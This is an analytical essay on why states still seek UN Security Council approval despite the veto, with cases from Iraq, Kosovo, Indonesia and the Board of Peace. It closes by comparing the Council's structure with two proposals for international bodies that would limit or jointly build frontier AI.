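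Nuclear deterrence explains the absence of a third world war better than the Council does. A government that attacks a nuclear power risks its own destruction, whether or not the two countries belong to the same council. The League of Nations gave its permanent members a veto before nuclear weapons existed, and they still went to war with each other. India and Pakistan have no veto, but they have kept their fighting limited since both openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons but Beijing still had no seat on the Council, and they too stopped well short of full-scale war.

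None of these comparisons is conclusive. Japan and Germany had left the League by the time the Second World War began, and India and Pakistan had fought limited wars before they had nuclear weapons. American alliances, trade and the memory of two world wars may also have restrained the great powers. The relative peace since 1945 could also be luck. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that it would have to last at least another century before it clearly departed from the earlier pattern of large wars.

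The UN may have helped in other ways. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Soviet Union vetoed a Council draft on the crisis, but the talks that ended the blockade began with a private conversation between the American and Soviet delegates at the UN. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Secretary-General, U Thant, passed proposals between Washington and Moscow. The veto gave both governments a reason to stay in the UN, where they could meet. This plausibly contributed to peace, but much less than defenders of the veto usually imply.

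### Whom the Council can coerce

The Council still makes decisions while its permanent members argue. In June 2026 it unanimously renewed its sanctions concerning the Democratic Republic of the Congo, its political mission in Afghanistan and its observers on the Golan Heights. According to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast* (2026), divisions constrained the Council's response to the worst crises of 2025, but it still adopted important resolutions on Gaza and Haiti. In Haiti it authorised an international force to fight the gangs that controlled most of the capital. China and Russia had doubts about the plan but abstained.

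Most of the countries where the Council imposes sanctions or sends troops are poor or have weak governments, and no permanent member has enough at stake to block action. The Council can also act against countries with strong militaries. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies in 1990, but no permanent member would use a veto to protect it. Syria had a smaller army, but Russia protected it, and for over a decade the Council could not impose even an arms embargo. Such protection can end when the permanent member's interests change.

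The five permanent members don't depend on anyone's protection, because each can veto any sanctions or military action against itself, however many other members support it. The Council can therefore act against weak or isolated states when the five agree or abstain, but not against one of the five.

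## Iraq, 2003: why states still seek the Council's approval

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 without the Security Council's approval, after trying for months to get it. In May it went back to the Council for a resolution on the occupation, and governments that had opposed the war voted for one. The United States had just shown that it could overthrow a government without the Council, so it is not obvious why it still wanted the Council's support or why the other members gave it.

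### From resolution 1441 to the invasion

In September 2002 President Bush told the General Assembly that the UN would become irrelevant if it did not enforce its demands that Iraq disarm. After eight weeks of bargaining, the Council adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November by fifteen votes to none. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of the disarmament terms set after the 1991 Gulf War, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply, strengthened the inspections and warned of "serious consequences". If the inspectors reported obstruction, the Council would meet to "consider" the situation. France and Russia had wanted to require a further Council decision before anyone used force, but the United States refused. The vote was unanimous partly because each side could interpret the text in its own way.

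In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed it most, because he faced a revolt in his party and the attorney general had advised that a second resolution was the safest legal course.

The sponsors had four votes, including Bulgaria's. France, Germany, Russia, China and Syria opposed the draft. The other six members, Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, were undecided. The sponsors needed five of the six, so any two could defeat the draft by voting no or abstaining. Several of the six depended on American aid, and Chile was waiting for the United States to sign a trade agreement, but the sponsors never secured the five votes. On 10 March President Chirac announced that France would vote no whatever the circumstances. The sponsors withdrew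 the draft a week later, blaming France, and the invasion began on 20 March. The draft would probably have failed for lack of votes even without a French veto.

The invading governments then claimed the Council's authority anyway, arguing that Iraq's violations had revived the permission to use force that the Council gave in 1990 to expel Iraq from Kuwait. Most international lawyers rejected this argument, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan later called the war illegal.

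### The return to the Council

Many people thought the Council would not recover. In *Screening power*, Thompson (2009) recalls that many commentators lamented its failure over Iraq. The legal article *The Will and Authority of the Security Council After Iraq* warned that unlawful conduct by permanent members could undermine the Council's authority.

On 22 May the Council adopted resolution 1483 by fourteen votes to none, with Syria absent. It recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, with the legal duties of that status, and let them spend Iraq's oil revenue for the benefit of Iraqis. It also ended the trade embargo. The resolution neither approved nor condemned the invasion.

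The reason was partly legal. The Council had imposed the embargo in 1990, and only the Council could lift it. Without a resolution, companies buying Iraqi oil would have risked lawsuits over who owned it. France and Russia, which had opposed the war, could not undo the occupation, but they could use the negotiations to get a role for the UN and some limits on the occupiers.

The United States also wanted other countries to share the burden. In July 2003 India declined to send troops, but said it could consider doing so under an explicit UN mandate. The Council unanimously authorised a multinational force in October, but India still sent nobody and few other governments offered many soldiers. The mandate had removed one objection to joining the occupation, but by then there was also an insurgency.

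Other governments paid most of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, but very little of the cost of the 2003 invasion. This comparison exaggerates the value of authorisation, because Iraq had annexed Kuwait in 1990 and frightened its other neighbours, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would have paid for protection anyway.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO had done something similar four years earlier. Yugoslav forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of their homes in the province of Kosovo, and Russia and China made clear that they would veto military action. NATO members never put a draft to the vote. They bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, beginning on 24 March 1999. Two days into the campaign, Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, which was defeated by twelve votes to three.

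When Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces in June, the Council approved the settlement in Resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration and authorised an international force led by NATO. China abstained; American aircraft had mistakenly bombed its embassy in Belgrade a month earlier. The NATO governments needed Russia's help to get Yugoslavia to accept terms, and both Russia and Yugoslavia wanted the UN to be formally in charge. An independent commission later called the war "illegal but legitimate".

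NATO's own approval was therefore good enough for its members to start a war but not to settle it with Russia and Yugoslavia.

### What approval might be worth

Political scientists disagree about why powerful states want the Council's approval. Ian Hurd argues that it is valuable as a symbol. *Legitimacy, Power, and the Symbolic Life of the UN Security Council* (Hurd 2002) starts from the gap between the Council's vast powers on paper and its lack of means to exercise them. The Council's power therefore depends on how governments regard it. They compete for its symbolic rewards, such as a seat, a place for their problem on the agenda or a UN label for their soldiers. *After Anarchy* (Hurd 2007) argues that states defer to an organisation they see as legitimate and invoke its symbols for their own purposes. This would explain why the invaders of Iraq insisted that a 1990 resolution authorised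 them, when they could have said they needed no authorisation.

Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, argues that governments use the Council's decisions to coordinate their responses to a very powerful state, whether or not they respect the Council. They worry about such a state going too far, but none wants to resist it alone. Suppose ten governments are deciding whether to deny an intervening power bases and money. If at least six refuse, they can restrain it and all of them gain. If fewer refuse, those that did only suffer retaliation. Each government should refuse if it expects at least five others to refuse, and cooperate if it does not. All ten can watch the same Council vote and use it to predict what the rest will do. A different public signal would work just as well if everyone expected everyone else to follow it. Binder and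 Heupel quote Voeten's description of the Council as an "elite pact".

Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* emphasises the information that Council approval gives other countries. Foreign leaders want to know whether the intervening state's aims are limited, and their publics want to know whether the policy will turn out well. The intervening state has reason to reassure them whatever the truth is, so approval from a body whose members have varied interests is more believable than the state's own assurances.

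How much an approval reveals about an intervening state's aims depends on who gives it. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all proposed interventions have limited aims and half are attempts at domination. A Council that includes sceptics approves 80 per cent of the limited ones and 10 per cent of the others. An observer who learns of its approval should then put the chance of limited aims at 89 per cent (0.8 divided by 0.9). An alliance of the intervening state's friends approves 95 per cent of the limited ones and 80 per cent of the others, so its approval raises the chance only from 50 to 54 per cent. A veto from a rival that opposes nearly everything is equally uninformative.

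| Account | What approval provides | What would reduce its value |
|---|---|---|
| Hurd: a symbol | Association with a body that others think has the right to decide | States no longer believing in that right |
| Voeten: a signal for coordination | An expectation that other states will not resist | Powerful states ignoring refusals at no cost |
| Thompson: information | Evidence of limited aims | Members that always approve, or always refuse |

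None of these accounts requires the Council to be fair. Hurd's requires states to believe that the Council is legitimate, which they can do while thinking its rules unjust. Voeten's requires only that governments watch the Council and expect other governments to do the same. Thompson's requires only that the Council's members disagree often enough for their agreement to be informative.

All three accounts predict that the United States would seek approval in 2003 and avoid losing a formal vote, so the episode offers little evidence for choosing between them. Voeten's account implies that other governments should have resisted an unauthorised war together. Many did withhold troops and money, but governments did not organise to punish the United States, and within two months the war's opponents had voted for resolution 1483. Thompson's account fits the sceptics' judgement better. They wanted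 to give the inspectors more time, and American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion. But foreign governments could read the inspectors' reports for themselves, so they may have learned little from the Council's deadlock.

### How governments and publics respond

Binder and Heupel's study of General Assembly speeches raises a difficult question for Hurd, who treats the Council's approval as a valuable symbol. They coded 1,531 statements from seven debates, held three years apart, and found that 73 per cent were negative. A symbol that most speakers criticise should not be worth much, and Binder and Heupel ask why states would want approval from a body they see as having so little legitimacy.

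Of the seven debates, the one in October 2003, seven months after the invasion of Iraq, was the most favourable to the Council, with 36 per cent of statements positive. The share then fell to 19 per cent in 2006. The war evidently did not cause an immediate collapse in the Council's reputation. Only three statements in all seven debates dealt with the Council's ability to restrain a great power's use of force, and all three were critical, so the statements do not support the conclusion that states admired the Council for refusing to approve the invasion.

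The complaints about procedure were mostly about being excluded. Of the 1,123 negative statements, 229 concerned transparency, 212 participation and 175 accountability, while 115 concerned great-power dominance, including the veto. Only 41 accused the Council of treating similar crises differently, a frequent complaint among outside critics. Governments that want more access to the Council presumably think its decisions matter.

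The measure has limits. On average 43 states spoke in each debate, some on behalf of larger groups, and states content with the Council had less reason to speak. Binder and Heupel also borrowed their threshold for low legitimacy, less than one third positive, from research on other institutions. The results are better evidence of what governments complain about than of how close any of them is to rejecting the Council.

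Public opinion research, mostly in the United States, tests the value of approval more directly. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found in 2004 that, in American uses of force since 1945, the usual rise in the president's popularity was as much as nine points larger when the Council supported the action. The Council's support may not have caused the whole difference, since popular operations may also be easier to get through the Council. Joseph Grieco and colleagues avoided this problem in 2011 with a survey experiment that described a hypothetical intervention to Americans and varied who had endorsed it. International endorsement mattered most to people who valued international organisations but had little confidence in the president. They seem to have treated it as a second opinion, much as Thompson's account suggests.

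Another body's approval may substitute for the Council's. In *Social Cues* (2025), Jonathan Chu argues from survey experiments that people look for the approval of liberal democracies in particular. If so, NATO's endorsement of the Kosovo war gave Western publics much of what they wanted from the UN, even though it meant little in Moscow or Beijing.

Real wars also change opinion in ways that hypothetical ones cannot. In a Gallup poll taken days before the invasion of Iraq, 54 per cent of Americans favoured invading if the Council rejected the second resolution, and 47 per cent if the government did not seek a vote at all. Bush did not seek a vote, and support still rose above 70 per cent once the fighting started. In Britain, a MORI poll that month found that about three quarters would support joining the war if the inspectors found evidence and the Council approved, and about a quarter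 if neither happened. A majority supported the war soon after it began. Authorisation probably matters most to a government that still has to persuade its parliament, or to foreign publics whose soldiers are not yet fighting.

### Indonesia leaves and comes back

If the Council were mainly a burden on the states it excludes, more of them might have left the UN. Only Indonesia has ever announced its withdrawal. President Sukarno was waging a low-level war against neighbouring Malaysia, which Indonesia regarded as a British creation. He pulled Indonesia out after Malaysia took a seat on the Security Council in January 1965, even though Malaysia had only the second half of a split term.

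Sukarno planned a rival organisation, the Conference of the New Emerging Forces, with Chinese support, and began building its headquarters in Jakarta. He lost power to the army over the following year, the conference never met, and the building became Indonesia's parliament. In September 1966 the new government told the UN that it would "resume full cooperation". The Assembly's president proposed treating the absence as a pause in cooperation rather than a withdrawal. Nobody objected, so Indonesia did not have to apply again and face a possible veto. Its foreign minister, Adam Malik, presided over the Assembly in 1971, when Beijing won China's seat.

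Indonesia returned as much because of its change of government as because of the UN itself, since the army wanted Western aid and an end to the conflict with Malaysia. Sukarno's difficulty in finding followers is better evidence about the UN. Dozens of new states shared his complaint that the great powers ran it, but none of them left with Indonesia.

The Council's critics had little to gain by leaving the UN. A state outside the UN loses its vote in the Assembly and its chance of an elected seat on the Council, but the Council can still order every member to stop trading with it. Switzerland, which didn't join until 2002, applied the Council's sanctions against Iraq from 1990 without having any say in them. A member can denounce the Council with almost no consequences, and most critics do that instead of leaving.

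Governments still held this position in September 2026. According to allAfrica's *Reform, or Lose Trust* (2026), those at the Assembly's annual debate questioned whether the UN could produce results, not whether it should exist. Kenya was asking to join the Council even as it complained that equality "ends at the doors of the Security Council".

According to the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, the United States has announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations and processes. It kept its permanent seat on the Security Council, which lets it block the Council's decisions. It then also set up an organisation whose members, unlike the Council's, it could choose.

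### The Board of Peace

President Trump's Board of Peace is the most ambitious recent attempt to do some of the Council's work outside the Council. The Council itself welcomed the Board in Resolution 2803, which also endorsed Trump's peace plan for Gaza. Israel and Hamas had already agreed to a ceasefire, and the United States could have set up the Board without the Council's approval. But governments that were considering sending troops wanted a UN mandate, as India had in 2003.

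The Board's charter, which Trump and other leaders signed in Davos in January 2026, covers much more than the Council authorised. Moitra (2026) points out in *The Charter of the Board of Peace* that the Council had authorised only an "international transitional body" for Gaza. That mandate expires at the end of 2027. The charter sent out with the invitations, which Magid reproduces in *Full text*, never mentions Gaza and gives the Board the task of securing peace in any area "affected or threatened by conflict".

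Only states that the chairman invites can join. They serve terms of up to three years, which the chairman can renew, but the limit does not apply to a state that pays more than $1 billion in cash in the first year. Each member has one vote and a majority decides, subject to the chairman's approval. The chairman can also remove a member unless two thirds of the others object, and makes the final decision on what the charter means. Amendments need the chairman's confirmation, and the most important ones also need every member's vote.

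The Board's charter names Donald Trump as the first chairman, separately from his role as the American representative, and sets no term. It therefore gives one person the kinds of privilege that the UN Charter gives five states: a place with no end date, a veto over decisions and a veto over amendments. The chairman can also dissolve the Board at any time, and it dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it.

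By September 2026 the Board of Peace listed 28 members on its website, including Israel, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Argentina and Hungary. About sixty states had received invitations. The United States is the only permanent member of the Security Council to have joined, and none of the G4 has. The Board gives Kosovo a seat it lacks at the UN, where Russia can veto its admission. The other members give up little by joining. They can leave at once by writing to the chairman, the charter does not oblige them to take part in any mission, and they keep their places at the UN.

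The Board of Peace has taken over much of the international work in Gaza, but it acts on the Council's authority and reports to it. In November 2026 it warned the Council that the ceasefire could collapse without swift action, according to Arab News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* (2026). To keep its UN mandate in Gaza after 2027, the Board will need another resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Members pledged $17 billion in February, but in May the Board's official account at the World Bank was still empty.

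The Board's members have meanwhile kept taking their other business to the Council. Bahrain, which belongs to both bodies, took the Gulf states' complaint about Iran there in March 2026. The United States took its plan for Western Sahara there in October, although Morocco sits on the Board. The United Arab Emirates, also on the Board, has a candidate for the next UN Secretary-General, and *Only 1 Permanent Member Voted Against UAE's Candidate in Latest Security Council Poll* (Banjo, 2026) reports on the Council's straw polls for the post.

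CIVICUS counts 44 Council resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, and only 61 per cent of them were unanimous. The Board cannot have caused this decline, because its charter dates from January 2026, but the decline does make an alternative to the Council more attractive.

The theories of authorisation may explain why the Board has so far been a poor substitute for the Council. Its chairman picks the members and can overrule them, so outsiders can learn little from its approval about whether an American plan is reasonable. States that have not joined are not bound by its decisions and have no reason to be guided by its votes. But the Board has been tried for less than a year, and it might become more useful if the Council could not agree even on Gaza.

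### Why the Council survives

The difficulty of amending the Charter explains why the Security Council has kept its old structure better than it explains why governments still use it. The UN's Trusteeship Council, for example, still exists but has had nothing to do since 1994, when it finished supervising the last colonies under UN trusteeship. World leaders agreed in 2005 to remove it from the Charter, but they have not passed the amendment. The Security Council might be just as idle if the amendment rule were the main reason it survived. Yet the United States returned to it in 2003, which the amendment rule did not require.

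For work that only the Council can do, the lack of an alternative better explains why states still seek its approval. Any government can found a new organisation, but it cannot make that organisation's decisions binding on states that stay out. A full replacement would need the United States, China and Russia to join, and they would have the same disagreements there. The lack of an alternative no longer protected the League of Nations by 1945, because the strongest states had already agreed to found the UN.

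It is harder to show that members value the Council for itself, since they may value it only because they have no alternative. Kosovo and Iraq are the best evidence. In both cases governments had another way to fight and used it, then returned to the Council for things their coalition could not provide. In Iraq, they needed some of those things only because of earlier Council decisions, above all the embargo. In Kosovo, the Council was useful instead because Russia was a member and would accept its terms.

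For most of the other members, staying in the UN is weak evidence that they value the Council, because membership costs so little. The poorest pay 0.001 per cent of the UN's regular budget, or tens of thousands of dollars a year. In return they get diplomatic contacts in New York, a vote in the Assembly and, once every few decades, perhaps a seat on the Council. A government could think the Council unfair and ineffective and still find membership worth the money.

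## Two proposals for a council of frontier AI states

Researchers have drafted two proposals for an international AI body in enough detail to compare with the UN Charter. Neither is government policy. In one, the United States and China would stop every country, including themselves, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the other, the United States and eight allies would build advanced AI together and try to stop anyone else from doing so first.

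### A council to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades.

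The treaty would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a chip performs. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers were using for near-leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a developer could not easily break the ban with a few unmonitored chips. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

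A technical body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, which "initially consists of" the United States and China. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general, set the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and rule on violations. It could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council could invite other countries to its discussions but would not have to give them a vote.

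Other articles give the United States and China privileges that do not depend on their Council seats. In any member country, a training run that needs approval would require written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body would also have to share everything it learned with both governments. If France joined the Executive Council, it would gain a veto but have no inspectors at these sites unless the Council amended those articles too.

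The United States and China could lower the training limit, add new duties or admit a third Council member without anyone else's consent. Under Article XIV, the Executive Council sends proposed amendments to all parties, but the amendments take effect once the Council's members agree. Scher and colleagues comment that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", yet the article gives the other parties only the right to make recommendations. The two governments' power is much greater than the permanent five's veto over amendments to the UN Charter, since even together the five cannot change the Charter without two thirds of the UN's members.

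The draft guarantees a review conference every three years, open to all parties, whereas the UN has never held its Charter review. But the conference could only assess how the treaty was working.

### Inspections, force and withdrawal

The veto would cause the most trouble when one Council member suspected the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections of suspected sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, but their draft requires every member of the Executive Council to agree. The United States therefore could not send inspectors to a suspected secret data centre in China without China's consent. The draft partly makes up for this by forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring. It also protects whistleblowers, and both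 governments would run their own verification programmes.

Scher and colleagues write that their Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such board, so they presumably mean the IAEA's. That board has no vetoes, so the Security Council is a closer precedent.

Article XII of the draft goes further than anything in the Charter. If a country has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It should normally try sanctions or appeal to the Security Council first, but it does not need the Executive Council's permission. The other parties agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can recommend penalties if it was unnecessary or disproportionate.

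The UN Charter, by contrast, generally reserves the use of force to the Security Council, apart from self-defence, and the veto protects each permanent member from Council action. Under the draft, the United States or China could veto a finding that it had broken the rules, since no clause requires a member to abstain in its own case. But even after a veto, an attack on its data centres would not breach the treaty, so in practice it would rely on its nuclear weapons for protection.

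The article's legal basis is also doubtful. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept earlier action against an imminent attack, but this would still not cover every forbidden training run. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties between UN members, and a country that never joined the agreement would not have consented to being bombed under it.

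A member could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests", a phrase borrowed from arms-control treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. The consequences would be far harsher than those of leaving the UN. When Indonesia left the UN, it lost its vote but kept its weapons and industry.

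### A consortium to build AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes almost the opposite project. The author wants a group of mostly democratic countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and later superintelligence, without letting any single country control the result. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

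The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would not be a founder, because including it would make China less likely to join. China could join later on lesser terms. The author assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. The author therefore starts from tests of usefulness, departs from them for political reasons and then fixes the list of names, much as the founders of the ILO and the IAEA did.

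Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty in the note's appendix sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Members could train models above the treaty's threshold only with the project's permission and under its supervision.

Votes would depend on equity, which members would buy by investing in the project:

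| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Only countries could vote, and the United States would hold at least 52 per cent of the votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block these alone, and any four founders could block them together.

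The draft treaty leaves out the second requirement, so it matters a great deal how votes are counted. Companies have no votes, and non-members in good standing probably have none either, because the treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership. Suppose companies buy the whole 23 per cent on sale. If a major decision needs two thirds of all equity, the United States needs almost 15 more percentage points from the other eight founders, which have exactly 15 between them. If they hold equal shares, any one of them could block the decision. If a major decision needs two thirds of the voting equity, the United States has 52 of 67 points, or 78 per cent, and could amend the treaty alone. It would keep its two thirds unless other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

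The note also describes physical limits on American control. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country could shut down any of them remotely. The project would encrypt its models and split them into parts, so that two thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to use them. The draft treaty omits both safeguards. In a footnoted version of the note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author concedes that the United States might not tolerate the shutdown switches. A milder alternative would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned.

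### The Intelsat model

The proposal's main model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat also tied votes to investment and gave the United States a majority at first. A small group quickly reached an interim agreement, and other countries joined. Members later negotiated a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes.

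Forethought's treaty would be interim too. Members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The UN Charter has no such deadline, and a dominant founder may accept a smaller share when the others renegotiate, as the United States did in Intelsat. But the draft does not specify what would happen if members failed to agree on a replacement. The project would also probably have built AGI by then, so the United States might need its partners much less than it did in Intelsat, where it needed other countries to build ground stations and carry calls.

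Forethought expects its project to be more feasible than one led by the UN, to concede less to authoritarian governments and to be less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. But the project would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race or a conflict. The risk of deadlock applies only to a UN project that the Security Council controlled. The UN's members could instead create a separate agency with its own board, as they did for nuclear energy.

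### The three texts compared

| | UN Charter | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States | The United States and China, "initially" | The United States and eight other founders |
| Who can block a decision | Any of the five | Either of the two | The United States; for major decisions, also any four founders |
| Who can amend | Two thirds of all members, including all five | The Executive Council, unanimously | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders; the draft treaty requires only the votes |
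| How others enter | UN membership and elected Council seats; a new permanent seat needs an amendment | Join the treaty; a Council seat needs the consent of both founders | Buy equity and accept the rules |
| What outsiders must give up | Freedom to ignore binding Council decisions | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters and some AI research | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission; non-members also lose access to frontier chips |
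| How a member leaves | No clause | Twelve months' notice, after giving up its large chip clusters | No clause |
| If a privileged member breaks the rules | It can veto action against itself | It can veto inspections and penalties, but others may use force | The United States can block enforcement; other founders may be able to shut down data centres |

"Outsiders" covers somewhat different groups in each column. The Charter binds nearly every state because nearly all have joined the UN. Under both AI proposals, members would also try to limit countries that never join, by denying them chips or AI trade. Scher and colleagues would also have members threaten force.

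The privileges differ from those of the permanent five in kind as well as in number. No permanent member can pass a Security Council resolution alone, but the United States could make most decisions in Forethought's project without any other vote, and under the other proposal the United States and China could together do almost anything. Neither proposed body has an equivalent of the Security Council's elected members.

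### Why so few members

Scher and colleagues argue that any agreement depends on the United States and China. In late 2025 they estimated that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. They want power over the agreement to reflect that dependence. They also argue that the agreement will be easier to adapt if few countries have to approve each change, which matters because a new training method can make existing limits useless.

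The draft leaves room for other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" to join the Executive Council, but it sets no test for which states qualify. Governments would decide membership by bargaining, and the draft's commentary acknowledges that countries such as the permanent five would join only if it suited their interests. Each new Council member would also have a veto.

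Forethought makes a similar argument about feasibility. The United States leads in AI and could try to build AGI alone, so it would accept partners only if it kept control of most decisions. The partners could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. For those eight countries, a small share of the votes may be better than none.

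These arguments explain why the leading AI states need special terms, but not why other countries should have no vote on amendments. The need for speed is a good reason to let a few officials change a training limit, but the thirty-day emergency power already allows that. Amending the treaty takes longer, and Scher and colleagues could have required the consent of, say, half of the other parties without slowing the response to a new danger. The four sponsors of the UN Charter stretched an argument in a similar way in 1945, when they cited the danger of fighting a great power to defend a veto over mediation.

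### The objection from excluded states

Governments have not debated these two drafts in public, but many have objected to a few countries controlling AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. At the UN's AI conference in Geneva in July 2026, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that AI was too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). China's ambassador there defended each country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

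India would have particular reason to object to the proposal by Scher and colleagues. An Indian university that wanted to train a modest model on 32 chips for a week would need Chinese officials to be present and to consent in writing. India has fought a border war with China and would have no matching right to inspect Chinese data centres. India also objected to a few industrial countries dominating the IAEA, although that agency would never have given one rival a veto over Indian research.

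The proposal is more equal in another respect. The United States and China would have more say over the rules, but they would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. Under the proposal, the two Council members would also pay the regular budget. A government that shared the fear of extinction could reasonably accept these terms.

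Forethought's project is harder to defend to outsiders. Its founding countries have about nine per cent of the world's population, and they would decide what values to build into an AI that might do most of the world's work. In return for promising not to build a competitor, other countries would get access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If every country were in good standing, Nigeria, with nearly three per cent of the world's people, would receive about 0.17 per cent of the equity and probably no vote. The members would decide who was in good standing, and outsiders could not enforce the promise about sovereignty.

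The note's author concedes much of this, calling the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but perhaps the only feasible way to get international control. The author fears the alternative, a single country building AGI alone, but has since grown more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe.

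### The universal route

The UN has tried to give every country a place in the discussion. Negotiations that followed its 2024 Global Digital Compact produced a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Oweke, who represented a group of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The panel's 40 experts wrote their first report in three months and presented it at the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants discussed safety, human rights and access to computing, and called for inclusive governance. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can issue binding rules.

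The Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants them to lead to something stronger. In November 2026 he called for common minimum standards for frontier AI, shared methods of checking risks and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Scher and colleagues' technical body would do similar work. Guterres did not say in his speech who would decide when governments disagreed about a risk, a question both drafts answer by giving power to a few.

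The US government rejects a global authority over AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). A year later he warned that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The United States would refuse the draft by Scher and colleagues on those principles, because it would let China veto American training runs. Forethought's project would be easier to reconcile with them, since the United States would control most of it.

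China says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and emphasises help for developing countries. China gives up little by taking this position while the UN's AI bodies can only advise, and the position appeals to governments that resent American dominance. China might be less enthusiastic about a UN agency that could inspect its data centres.

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. This resembles one of the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest, direct communication between senior AI officials. Their later steps would require each country to declare its data centres and let the other inspect them, which neither has agreed to do.

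### The Security Council and AI

Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China said there that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor people. The Council discussed AI again in December 2024 and September 2025. The Stimson Center notes that France was the only permanent member among the four Council members that issued a joint statement on AI at the end of 2025.

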